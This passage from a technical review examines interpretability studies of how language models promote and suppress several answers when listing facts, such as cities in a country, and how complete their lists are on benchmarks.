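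An increase of 0.55 also means that the next answer's probability averaged at least 0.55 after the restoration. The models therefore concentrated probability on one answer at each step, but they could still have promoted several. If Lyon has a probability of 60% and Marseille 10%, their logits differ by only about 1.8.

The rest of the evidence shows what happens at the last position, for the example of France.

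In the middle layers, attention to "France" raises the logit of "France" itself. It also raises the logits of the three cities, particularly around layer 25, but by much less. Yan and Jia conclude that attention mainly copies information about the subject to the last position.

**MLP layers promote all the answers.** From the middle layers onwards, MLP layers give all three cities positive logits, which are much larger than those from attention. This happens at every answer step, including the first, before the model has written Lyon or Marseille. The knockout differences are also positive for all three cities, so the promotion depends at least partly on attention to the subject.

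**Late layers lower the subject's logit.** From around layer 28, attention to "France" lowers the logit of "France", and the MLP layers lower it further. This presumably stops the model from naming the country as one of its own cities. It could also make the model less likely to give a valid answer that begins with the subject's name, such as Mexico City for Mexico. At about the same depth, the attention and MLP layers also begin to lower the logits of answers already given.

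These results favour a modified version of the second mechanism. Most of the visible promotion came from MLP layers at the last position, after attention had moved information about the subject there. Yan and Jia had earlier suggested that the model might extract all the answers from the subject's representation.

Attention promoted answers more clearly for cities than for songs or films, though even for cities it promoted the subject more than the answers. One possible reason is that a model associates Paris with France more strongly than it associates most songs with their singers, so more of the answer is already readable at the subject's token. Another is that the measurements cover only the first token of each answer. "Paris" is linked to one country, whereas "Shape", the first word of Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You", has no particular link to the singer outside that title.

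### Many candidates for a single answer

Models also raise many candidates when only one of them is right. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model. Besides the right answer, they tracked other words associated with the subject, such as "Rome", and other objects that fit the relation, such as "Spain". They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

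- Some attention heads read from the subject and raise facts about it, whatever the prompt asks for. One raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is about Jordan's country.
- Others read from the words for the relation and raise many objects of the right type, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both. They raise many objects of the right type, with some preference for the correct one.
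- MLP layers raise many objects of the right type without favouring the correct one.

Most of these contributions could not produce the right answer alone. "Italy" ranks highest because some contributions promote things associated with the Colosseum and others promote countries. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes recall as a sum of several mechanisms that act at the subject, the relation and the last position.

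The same sum works for a relation with several answers. In this made-up example, the prompt is a request for a city in France, and each kind of support adds 3 points.

| Token | Support from the subject | Support from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Lyon | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Madrid | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Loire | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Paris and Lyon are equally probable, and each is about 20 times as probable as Madrid or the Loire. Because the addition doesn't have to favor a single answer, a model can promote several with the same mechanism it uses to promote one. Nichani and colleagues' one-layer construction relies on the same principle.

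To list several answers, a model also needs a signal about what it has already written, which single-answer recall does not require. When only one answer is right, a wrong candidate such as Madrid usually ranks below the right one because it lacks one kind of support. At the second step of a list, Paris has both kinds of support, but the model has to give a different answer because it has already written Paris.

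In Yan and Jia's results, MLP layers did most of the promotion, whereas Geva and colleagues had found that attention layers were about twice as likely as MLP layers to write an update with the final answer as its top token. The results are only loosely comparable because the two teams used different models, relations and measures. In Yan and Jia's data, the role of attention also varied between relations.

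### Does the promotion depend on the subject?

In Pythia, the MLP layers raised the logits of objects of the right type, whatever the subject. If the MLP layers in Llama and Mistral did the same, then for the subject France they would give positive logits to Madrid and Rome as well as to Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Positive logits for the three French cities therefore don't, alone, show that these layers recall which cities are in France.

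The knockout differences are better evidence. Promotion that doesn't depend on the subject would be the same with and without attention to "France", so it would cancel out in the subtraction. The differences were positive, so at least some of the promotion depends on the subject. They may understate how much, because tokens after "France", such as the colon and the "1", can also pick up information about the country, and the last position could still attend to them.

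Yan and Jia did not measure any incorrect cities, so a positive difference for Lyon does not show that the effect is limited to French cities. Attending to "France" might also promote Brussels and Geneva.

A layer could also give all three cities positive logits without changing their probabilities, by raising every token's logit equally. Chughtai and colleagues corrected for this by measuring each logit relative to the vocabulary average, but Yan and Jia's formula has no such correction. Still, a uniform increase can't explain the whole pattern Yan and Jia found, because in late layers the knockout differences were negative for the subject and positive for the answers.

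### How many answers are "all" the answers?

Yan and Jia conclude that the models promote all possible answers and then suppress the ones already given. They measured only the three answers that the model went on to write. In their dataset, 154 countries have at least ten cities, so they left at least seven valid cities unmeasured for each of these countries.

The three measured cities are also a biased sample. With greedy decoding, the model writes a city because its first token has the highest logit at that step, so the written cities are among those the model scores highest. If the weights store 40 French cities, the results would look much the same whether the MLP layers raised the logits of all 40 or only the top five.

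In a further check with five answers, only the film relation gave at least 100 fully correct lists from both models (582 from Llama and 422 from Mistral). The main patterns were the same at the fourth and fifth steps as at the first three, so the mechanism is not specific to lists of three. This extends the finding only slightly, because the two extra answers were again ones that the model wrote.

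Averaging can also hide whether the answers were raised together in any single list. If the MLP layers raised the second answer by 4 points at step 1 and left the third unchanged in half of the lists, and did the reverse in the other half, the average would be 2 points for each, even though no list had both answers raised. This extreme case is unlikely, but averages can't rule it out, whereas a count of the lists in which all three answers were raised at the first step would.

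Answers that share a first token can also make it look as if the model is promoting several answers when it isn't. One of Llama's lists for Meryl Streep included both *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*, so the logit for "The" was counted for both films. This makes the results for cities easier to interpret than those for films.

Finally, the analysis covers only fully correct lists. This excluded more than 85% of the artists and actors, and the rest are probably better known than average. The analysis also doesn't exclude correct guesses. In Saynova and colleagues' results, correct guesses depended more on late MLP layers at the last position, which are among the layers where Yan and Jia saw answers promoted.

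Yan and Jia suggest that future work should look at incorrect answers. For example, if Llama wrongly lists Geneva as a French city, a researcher could check whether the same MLP layers promoted both Geneva and Paris. If they did, positive logits from these layers would indicate what the model is about to write, whether or not it is true.

### Cities the model did not write

To test whether the model promotes the whole set, researchers would have to measure other cities too. The table shows what four possible explanations predict for the MLP layers at step 1.

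| What the layers promote | Paris, Lyon, Marseille (written later) | Toulouse, Nice (valid but not written) | Madrid, Turin (in other countries) | Loire (French but not a city) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next few answers | raised | not raised | not raised | not raised |
| The set of French cities | raised | raised | not raised | not raised |
| Cities in general | raised | raised | raised | not raised |
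| Anything French | raised | raised | not raised | raised |

All four explanations predict the same result for the cities that Yan and Jia measured. The knockout differences are evidence against general promotion of cities as the full explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other three. Measuring valid cities that the model left out would test whether promotion extends beyond the model's list, and measuring invalid objects would test whether it is specific to the relation and the subject. The comparison should match cities by how often they appear in text, because a model may give any famous city a higher logit than an obscure one.

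If the model turned out not to raise Toulouse, either its weights might not store Toulouse as a French city, or they might store it but the prompt does not activate it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives an example of the second case, a question about where the band Oasis played its first show.

To find cities that the model can certainly retrieve, a researcher could ask it for five, note the fourth and fifth, and then measure their logits at step 1 of the prompt that asks for three. Llama got all five cities right for 92 countries and Mistral for 87, which is enough for a first test. If the logits of the fourth and fifth cities rose more than those of equally common cities in other countries, this would be good evidence that several objects are active beyond those the model is about to write.

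No published study seems to have made this comparison for one-to-many relations. Zucchet and colleagues' theory of how models learn sets centers on the gap between right and wrong tokens, but they did not measure that gap for factual lists. The scoring method already exists in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), which pairs each prompt with several positive and several negative answers and compares their average logits in six models. The accuracies on negated prompts were typically within about six percentage points of those from a single pair of answers. For cities, an average could hide whether one city was raised strongly or ten were raised slightly, so counting how many valid cities outrank their matched invalid ones would be better.

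*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses a task with far more answers. Five open models name as many animals as they can while the researchers analyse or alter the models' hidden states. But the prompt gives only a general category, with no subject like France, so the task doesn't test how a model gets from one subject to its objects.

### Choosing between objects by year

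In the closest later test, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied relations in which the right object depends on the year. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only cases in which the model gave different, correct answers for at least two years.

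One experiment replaced the hidden state at the subject's last token in a prompt about one year with the state from a prompt about another year. If the correct answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020, putting the 2010 state into the 2020 prompt should raise the logit of Real Madrid and lower that of Juventus. This happened in all four models, with the largest effect in the middle layers. The logits of objects that were correct in other years hardly changed on average.

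Niwa and colleagues measured valid objects that the model was not about to write, but their result doesn't show whether those objects were being promoted. An object whose logit stays the same could be strongly promoted in both runs or in neither. Also, only one club is right for a given year, so there is good reason for a model to favour one object over the others, which isn't the case with a prompt like "List three cities from France".

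The experiment shows that words before the subject can change which objects the subject's hidden state supports. Yan and Jia's prompts all put the relation first, so at the token "France" the model can already attend to "List three cities from" and may enrich the subject with cities in particular. They did not test prompts such as "France has the city", where the state at "France" forms before the model processes the relation.

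### Recall or amplification

Yan and Jia raise a more basic doubt about their own results. When an MLP layer raises the logit of "Lyon", it may be retrieving Lyon from its weights or strengthening information about Lyon already in the residual stream. Early decoding gives a positive logit in both cases.

If the late MLP layers retrieve the cities, attention brings information about France to the last position, and theCITIES come from those layers' weights. If they amplify the cities, early MLP layers have already added them at the token "France", as the standard account proposes. Attention then carries the cities to the last position in a form that early decoding can't recognise, and the late MLP layers convert them into output tokens. Knocking out attention to the subject would weaken the promotion in both cases. The causal tracing results don't settle this either, because MLP layers were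 important both at the subject and at the last position.

A second experiment by Niwa and colleagues shows how much early decoding of attention can miss. They transferred only the information that attention carries directly from the year to the last position from one run to another. This closed 37–49% of the gap between the logits of the two competing objects. When they held the MLP outputs at the last position fixed, the same transfer closed no more than about 1%. The information therefore had almost no effect on the logits until the MLP layers used it. Attention to "France" might similarly deliver information about Lyon that Token Lens can't show.

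Models may also use both retrieval and amplification. Hochman and colleagues joined the early layers of one working path for a fact to the later layers of another, and for about a third of prompts at least one of these combinations still gave the right answer. If a model can compute the same fact in several ways, an MLP layer might retrieve Lyon for one prompt and only strengthen it for another. Yan and Jia suggest that retrieval and amplification may also alternate within a single run.

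A researcher could separate them by testing what attention delivers from "France" before the late MLP layers act on it. The test would fit a linear map from such vectors to city names for some countries, then apply it to others, including France. If the map ranked Lyon and Marseille highly for France, the cities must have been present before the late MLP layers. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cities could still be there in a form that a linear map can't read.

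## What answers already given do to the next one

When Llama or Mistral lists French cities, the MLP layers raise the logit of "Paris" at every answer step, even after the model has written it. To avoid repeating it, the model has to cancel this increase with a fairly large correction. If Paris starts with a probability of 60% and Lyon with 15%, Paris's logit is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. To make Lyon 20 times as probable as Paris, the model has to lower Paris's logit by 1.4 + ln 20, or about 4.4, relative to Lyon's.

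Yan and Jia considered two mechanisms. One keeps the support for Paris from building up, and the other subtracts from it later. Researchers had already found both in GPT-2 Small, in tasks that require no factual recall.

### Turning attention away from a repeated name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average logit gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

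They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, most of which take part in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a duplicate.
2. At the last position, inhibition heads pick up this record and change where later heads attend.
3. The later heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

The model favors "Mary" over "John" because it copies less of "John". It's harder to see how this would work for recalled cities. "John" and "Mary" are at different places in the prompt, so the model can attend to one and not the other. But to recall Paris, Lyon or Nice, the model has to attend to the same word, "France", so attending less to it would weaken all three.

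Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attended to "Mary" and lowered its logit, the reverse of copying. This made the right answer less likely. The researchers speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when its prediction is wrong.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of these two heads does in ordinary text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

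1. Earlier layers raise the logit of "love", because the word has already appeared.
2. At the last position, the head attends back to "love". Where it attends depends on the current prediction, so it picks out words that the hidden state favours and that are already in the text.
3. The head adds a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war" come out ahead.

They checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a hidden state that favours a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. In 84.70% of cases, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits fall most. When they then removed everything the head does except these two operations, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

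The same rule would work for a list of cities. At the second answer step, it would treat the candidates as follows.

| Token | Do earlier layers promote it? | Is it already in the text? | Does the head lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes | yes |
| Lyon | yes | no | no |
| France | yes | yes | yes |
| three | no | yes | no |

The head needs no separate record of which answers the model has used. It also doesn't have to shift attention away from "France", so "France" still supports Lyon as an answer.

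But the rule is crude. In the sentence about the drink, the right answer, "Mary", is both promoted and already in the text, so the head lowers it, though not by enough to change the outcome. The rule suits a list of recalled cities better, because the model should normally avoid cities already in the text.

Sometimes the context calls for a repeat. *France or Spain or Germany or France*, a 2026 study of redundant lists, examined induction heads in Llama-2-7B, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and promote whatever followed it. These heads attended strongly to an earlier list item when the context called for repeating it, but not in a control text. Avoiding repeats is therefore one of several influences on the next item, and other heads can promote a repeat.

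### A signal about position

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined what the inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They split each head's weight matrix into simple components, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. For most of the inhibition heads, removing a single component weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

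They then varied the strength of a component by hand. The name mover avoided the first name in the sentence when they pushed the component one way and the second name when they pushed it the other way, whatever the names were. The signal therefore marks a position in the text and carries no information about the name. In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a repeat would be wrong. In comma-separated lists, for example, they attended from a comma back to earlier items.

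A position signal can stop a model from copying the first item in the list again. But an MLP layer can also raise the logit of "Paris" using information about France, without copying it from the list. To block this, the model would have to connect the recalled "Paris" with the one already written, as copy suppression does.

### Earlier answers in a list of recalled facts

Yan and Jia found suppression of this kind in lists of cities, songs and films. From about layer 28 of 32, the attention output gave a negative logit to the first answer at step 2 and to the first two answers at step 3. Token Lens, applied to the earlier answers, also gave them negative logits in the late layers.

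MLP layers lower the logits of answers already given at about the same depth. These layers have no direct access to other tokens, so they must be responding to information that attention has brought to the last position. To test this, Yan and Jia repeated their attention knockout, this time on the earlier answers. With attention intact, the MLP layers gave those answers lower logits, starting at around layer 27 for the first answer at step 2. They conclude that MLP layers amplify a suppression signal that starts in attention.

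This looks like copy suppression. The middle layers promote Paris, and late-layer attention to the written "Paris" then lowers it. Copy suppression would also explain why the late layers lower "France", which the middle layers promote and which is already in the prompt. Yan and Jia did not test whether the heads attend to the written "Paris" because the model is about to predict it again. This could be tested by removing the support for Paris from the hidden state just before layer 28. If copy suppression is at work, attention to the written "Paris" should fall.

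In the last few layers, attention and MLPs raise the answers' logits again, especially for answers the model hasn't written yet. Yan and Jia suggest that the model is adjusting its confidence at this point.

### Earlier answers as cues

Cutting attention to the earlier answers also reduced the MLP layers' support for the second and third answers at step 2 and for the third at step 3. So a written "Paris" makes another "Paris" less likely and also helps promote "Lyon" and "Marseille", though it helps less than the subject does.

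Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses earlier computation. It had already promoted all three cities when it was about to write Paris, and later positions can attend to the resulting hidden states. Two simpler explanations are also possible. The token "Paris" can attend to "France", so its hidden state may just be another source of information about the country. Or the first answer may show what kind of thing belongs in the list, in which case it would make cities in any country more likely, not just French ones.

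The measurements can't separate these explanations because they cover only the subject and the three correct answers. Replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in the list would help distinguish them. If the cue is about the type of answer, Lyon should keep most of its support, and if it is about France, Lyon should lose some. Measuring Toulouse, which the model did not go on to write, would show whether earlier answers can activate cities other than the next two. If they can, a city that is inactive at the first step of a long list could still become active at the tenth.

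### What adding noise to an answer removes

Yan and Jia also used causal tracing on the earlier answers, adding noise to one of them instead of to the subject. Restoring activations raised the probability of the next answer by up to about 0.55. Restoring attention outputs helped most at the last position, in the middle and final layers. Restoring MLP outputs helped most at the earlier answers in early layers and at the last position in late layers.

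Suppose the noise makes "Paris" unrecognisable at step 2. The probability of Lyon could then fall for several reasons:

- Paris no longer appears in the text, so nothing suppresses it and the model is about to write it again.
- The model has lost a cue that helped bring up Lyon.
- The first item is now gibberish, so the text no longer looks like a list of cities and the model expects something else.

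Only the last of these is damage to the list format, but the experiment tracks the probability of a single answer, which combines all three. The attention cuts show that suppression and cueing both occur, so format damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still account for a large share of the 0.55, but the results don't show how much.

Two checks would narrow this down. We could first look at what the model predicts after the noise. The cause is the missing suppression if Paris takes most of the probability, and the format if the top tokens aren't cities at all. We could also replace "Paris" with "Toulouse" instead of noise, which removes the specific answer and leaves a normal list.

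Adding noise to the subject gave almost the same figure of 0.55, but this doesn't show that earlier answers matter as much as the subject. Restoring an activation will usually bring an answer back to about its original probability at most. If both kinds of noise push Lyon's probability close to zero, and the best restoration recovers nearly all of it, both experiments will give roughly Lyon's original probability.

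### Attention from the last position to itself

The last position is the token just before the next answer, such as the full stop in "2.". Yan and Jia found that, from about layer 28, attention from this position to itself raises the logits of all three answers, with the largest increase for the answer due next. They conclude that the last position combines the results of recall and suppression to rank the right answer first.

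However, the last token's attention to itself can't bring in anything from other tokens. It transforms the hidden state already there and adds the result back. By layer 28, that state contains the MLP layers' support for the cities and possibly some of the suppression. The finding therefore shows that late layers strengthen a ranking that already exists at the last position, but not how that ranking arose.

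When Yan and Jia cut this self-attention in every layer, the final MLP layers gave higher logits to the subject and to all three answers, with the largest increase for the answer due next. They interpret this as a possible backup, in which MLP layers make up for the missing support. They compare it with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which certain heads started copying names only after the researchers disabled the usual name movers.

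Part of the increase could instead come from weaker suppression. If the late layers suppress whatever the model is about to predict, removing some of the support for Lyon would also reduce how much they suppress it. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect in the task with John and Mary. After they disabled the name movers, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the model's compensation.

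The method may also contribute to the increase in logits after self-attention is cut. Yan and Jia divide every logit by the size of the final hidden state. If the cut makes that state smaller, and they computed its size separately for each run, the same MLP output would decode to larger logits after the cut. A few unrelated words would serve as a control, because this scaling should increase their logits too.

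The cut is also drastic. *How Language Models Process Negation* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and an earlier version of Mistral 7B, the last position gives 78–80% of its attention to itself and the first token combined. The researchers left both connections in place when they disabled attention, to avoid disrupting the model too severely. They don't say how much attention each token gets, but removing self-attention in all layers could put a model into states that never occur in normal use.

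### Do promotion and suppression depend on each other?

Yan and Jia next asked whether different attention heads handle promotion and suppression. They decoded each head's output at the last position and compared its logit for a token with those of the other heads in the same layer:

promotion: logit > layer mean + one standard deviation

suppression: logit < layer mean − one standard deviation

They did this for the first tokens of the subject and the three answers. A head counted as promoting on a given input if it promoted at least one of the four tokens, and as suppressing if it suppressed at least one, so it could count as both. They averaged over inputs to get a promotion rate and a suppression rate for each head. Heads with a high promotion rate also tended to have a high suppression rate at all three answer steps, and Yan and Jia conclude that promotion and suppression may not be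 independent.

This measure can't show that, because a head's rates also depend on how large its outputs are. A head that writes large vectors will often produce logits far above the layer mean for one token and far below it for another, while a head that writes almost nothing will rarely do either. The table shows what happens if a head's four logits vary at random around the layer mean, with no connection between promotion and suppression.

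| Spread of the head's logits | Promotion rate | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the layer's standard deviation | 9% | 9% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as large | 77% | 77% |

The two rates are perfectly correlated across these heads. Another problem is that the threshold is relative to the layer. If most heads in a layer raise "Lyon" strongly, a head that raises it only slightly counts as suppressing it. Even if a correlation remained after correcting for both problems, it would only show that the same heads do both jobs, not that either job depends on the other.

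Experiments that change one process and measure the effect on the other give better evidence. In copy suppression, suppression depends on promotion. The heads make a word less likely because earlier layers favour it, so they suppress it less when those layers stop favouring it.

Promotion doesn't depend on suppression in the same way. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked the John and Mary task during the training of Pythia models and found that copying develops before suppression. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. At that point, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention. Replacing the outputs of the heads that copied the repeated name with average outputs from other prompts shifted the logit difference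 between the two names by 0.80 in favour of the right one.

Transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into the early model produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, across three model sizes. Copying and suppression are therefore at least partly separate, and a model can copy for a while without suppressing much.

These experiments concern names copied from a prompt. An equivalent test for recalled facts would disable the heads that lower Paris at step 2 and check whether the middle layers still support Lyon as strongly. If they do, and Paris becomes the top prediction again, recall doesn't depend on suppression.

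### Excluding an answer that isn't in the text

A question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" also requires a model to avoid one particular answer, but "Madrid" doesn't appear in the text, so no attention head can attend to it.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put questions like this to eight models, using only cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. The models repeated the original answer 37–71% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was of the right type, such as another city, 87–98% of the time.

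They then examined the successful cases, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B, and found three changes at the last position:

- Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens retrieval of Madrid.
- Others attend more to words such as "the capital of" and support many answers of that type.
- Certain MLP neurons promote a favourite alternative, such as Paris.

To test whether these parts matter, Yoon and colleagues restored them to the values they have for the ordinary question. Restoring five heads moved the balance between the original and new answers 21% of the way back, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. Restoring 256 neurons moved it 25% of the way, compared with almost nothing for random neurons.

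The neurons' main effect may be suppression, though. When the researchers doubled the change that negation causes in these neurons, the log probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1, so the alternative became more likely only relative to the original.

*How Language Models Process Negation* puts more weight on promotion. At the last position, attention in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B promoted words related to the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas", in over 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the original idea in over 30%. These figures count how often a related word appeared among the ten most promoted or ten most suppressed tokens, so they don't measure which effect changes the answer more.

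Both studies show that a model can keep the type of answer while changing which member it favours, which a list also requires. But weakening retrieval from "Spain" would work poorly for a list. The new answer to a negated question can come from anywhere, so Paris is acceptable as a city that is not the capital of Spain, whereas the second city in a list of French cities must still be in France. This fits Yan and Jia's results, in which the MLP layers keep promoting answers already given and the suppression comes later.

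Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which is not what copy suppression would predict. A copy-suppressing head should respond more strongly to a confident prediction, because the prediction directs its attention. It can only do so if the answer is already in the text, as it is in a list. When models failed, the same changes occurred but were too weak. One of the heads cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Strengthening the changes reduced repeats in all four models tested, although more than half of the failures remained in each.

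### Where suppression can break

**Shared first tokens.** Copy suppression works on tokens, and two valid answers can begin with the same token. After a model has written "Saint-Étienne", lowering "Saint" would also make Saint-Denis and Saint-Malo less likely. This seems to matter less for some common first tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that the tokens suppressed least by the attention head they studied are mostly function words, including "The". In one of Yan and Jia's examples, Llama listed *The Devil Wears Prada* first and *The Iron Lady* second, so any suppression of "The" was too weak to prevent its reuse.

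The model then has to avoid the repeat one token later. After "2. The", induction heads would tend to promote "Devil", because it followed "The" before. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with strong copy suppression also tend to counteract this pattern, and the head they studied had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on both measures. Yan and Jia decoded only the first token of each answer, so their results don't show what happens at "Devil".

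**Several names for one thing.** A list that includes both "Mumbai" and "Bombay" repeats a city without repeating a word. Suppression extends beyond exact matches. In 42% of the cases where the GPT-2 head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most, but it suppressed another token more. In 90% of those cases, the other token was a related form, such as a plural, a capitalised version or a different split of the same word. For example, attending to "keley", the end of "Berkeley", suppressed the whole word "Berkeley". The negation studies found similar effects, such as "Europeans" being suppressed along with "Europe".

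All these variants share letters or a root, but "Bombay" and "Mumbai" don't. To avoid giving both as answers, a model would have to suppress the city itself or recognise that the two names refer to the same place. These results give no direct evidence that a model can do either.

**Long lists.** A head's attention weights add up to one. If a head puts 60% of its attention on used answers and divides it equally, each answer gets 30% when there are two, but only 3% when there are twenty. This dilution would matter less for a head that attends mainly to the strongest current prediction, because it could ignore used answers that are no longer close to the top. Yan and Jia saw suppression continue through the fifth answer in lists of films. They didn't extend the analysis to ten answers because the models produced too few fully correct lists.

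The best evidence on longer lists comes from a task that doesn't require recall. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had the model supply the missing one. They found that three components of the inhibition heads together form a space in which different regions direct attention to different items. As the list grew, the regions shrank, and at around nine or ten items they began to break up.

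When the researchers set these components by hand to values suited to the right item's position, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The model was therefore using the available space poorly, and the space also became crowded with more objects. Recalled cities may not have the same limit, since suppressing them doesn't require the model to single out one position among many.

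Suppression can also be missing when a model is stuck repeating itself, where it would be most useful. The 2025 paper *Repetitions are not all alike* measured how much each attention head contributed to these repetition loops. When the loop arose from an ordinary prompt, most heads supported the repetition to some degree and none significantly suppressed it.

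## Order, stopping and completeness of the finished list

In 2026, a system built on a 24-billion-parameter model scored 95% at listing the countries that border a given country, but only 37% at listing the winners of a given award. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of the full set that the list covers. A low score can occur even when the model has stored the missing names, because it may fail to retrieve them or end the list too early.

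### Scoring a set

Suppose a benchmark counts eight French cities as valid, and a model lists Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice and Geneva. Four of its five answers are right:

precision = right answers / answers given = 4/5 = 80%

recall = right answers / valid answers = 4/8 = 50%

F1 = 2 × right answers / (answers given + valid answers) = 8/13 = 62%

F1 does not depend on order, and very different lists can have the same score. A list with all eight correct cities and ten wrong ones also gets 62%.

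*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses a stricter scheme for obscure facts with several verified accounts. A response with no wrong answers is complete if it contains every valid answer and partial if it contains only some. Any other response fails, as the list with Geneva would. The share of non-failed responses that are complete measures completeness separately from error.

### How complete current lists are

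The main source of recent figures is LM-KBC, a challenge in which teams build knowledge base entries from a language model alone. The 2026 edition allowed open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, and banned web search and further training (AKBC, 2026). The right answer could contain no objects, one object or hundreds. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes the system that scored 95% and 37%. The table compares that system with the winner of the 2025 edition, as reported in *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025).

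| Relation | Valid answers | 2025 winner, 8 billion parameters | Bui and colleagues, 24 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and land neighbours | none to many | 89% | 95% |
| Company and stock exchanges | none to several | 54% | 73% |
| Award and winners | up to hundreds | 8% | 37% |
| Person and city of death | none or one | 56% | 53% |
| Place and area | one | 32% | 77% |
| Venue and capacity | one | 9% | 23% |
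| All records | | 44% | 62% |

Other systems took the top three places at AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026), so 62% is not the year's best result. The two columns are only roughly comparable because the organisers corrected the data between editions.

The overall score is a poor measure of how well a system handles long lists. It averages over records, and only 10 of the 475 test records in 2026 were about awards, so a system could double its score on awards and barely change its overall score. Nearly two-thirds of the records were about areas, capacities and cities of death, which have at most one right answer.

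Comparing scores from different years can mislead for a similar reason. The top score on the LM-KBC test leaderboard fell from 92% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, but the organisers chose harder relations for 2025, so the fall doesn't mean that models got worse.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, tested complete lists more directly. They used textbooks, scientific databases and official documents to write 1,183 questions about sets with fixed membership, such as the 88 constellations. The sets have between 5 and 161 members, with a median of 12. Eleven open models scored between 5.3% and 36.9%, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the highest.

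Gemma-3 12B scored 23.8% on those questions. *The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored between 81% and 93% on lists such as the planets, the German states and the chemical elements. The prompts and scoring methods differed, but most of this gap probably comes from the choice of sets, since lists of the planets appear many times in training data.

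Some of the low scores may also reflect how a model answers. Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.2% on the lists in KnowledgeBerg, below the smaller Gemma-3 4B at 16.5%, although it did far better on reasoning questions about the same sets. All these results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Earlier measurements

Singhania and colleagues (2023) split the task into ranking candidate answers and deciding where to cut the ranking. They gave BERT-large a sentence with one blank, such as "Italy and … share a border", and ranked the 500 most probable words. Removing words of the wrong type left about 120 candidates per question.

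| How they chose the answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number from the top | 54.1% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Every word above a learned probability | 57.9% | 59.2% | 47.4% |
| As many as BERT predicted there were | 27.7% | 59.5% | 35.1% |
| Every word BERT accepted in a yes/no check | 9.1% | 45.3% | 8.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 49.5% F1 came from a learned probability threshold for each relation, but the detailed results list it under the fixed number. With the best possible cutoff, F1 would have been 61.3%. The choice of cutoff therefore accounts for about 12 points of the shortfall from a perfect score, and the ranking itself accounts for the other 39. About 27% of valid objects ranked below the ideal cutoff, and about 28% never appeared among the candidates.

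BERT was poor at checking its own lists. When prompted for the number of objects, it almost always gave a number above ten, although the true average was between one and ten. In the yes/no check, it answered yes to nearly everything.

Kalo and Fichtel (2022) found that language models that reached an F1 of 52.90% on LAMA got only 17.62% on their new benchmark, *KAMEL*. KAMEL includes relations with several objects, but it also adds names longer than one token, literal values such as numbers, and a broader range of knowledge. Any of these could lower the score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from having several right answers.

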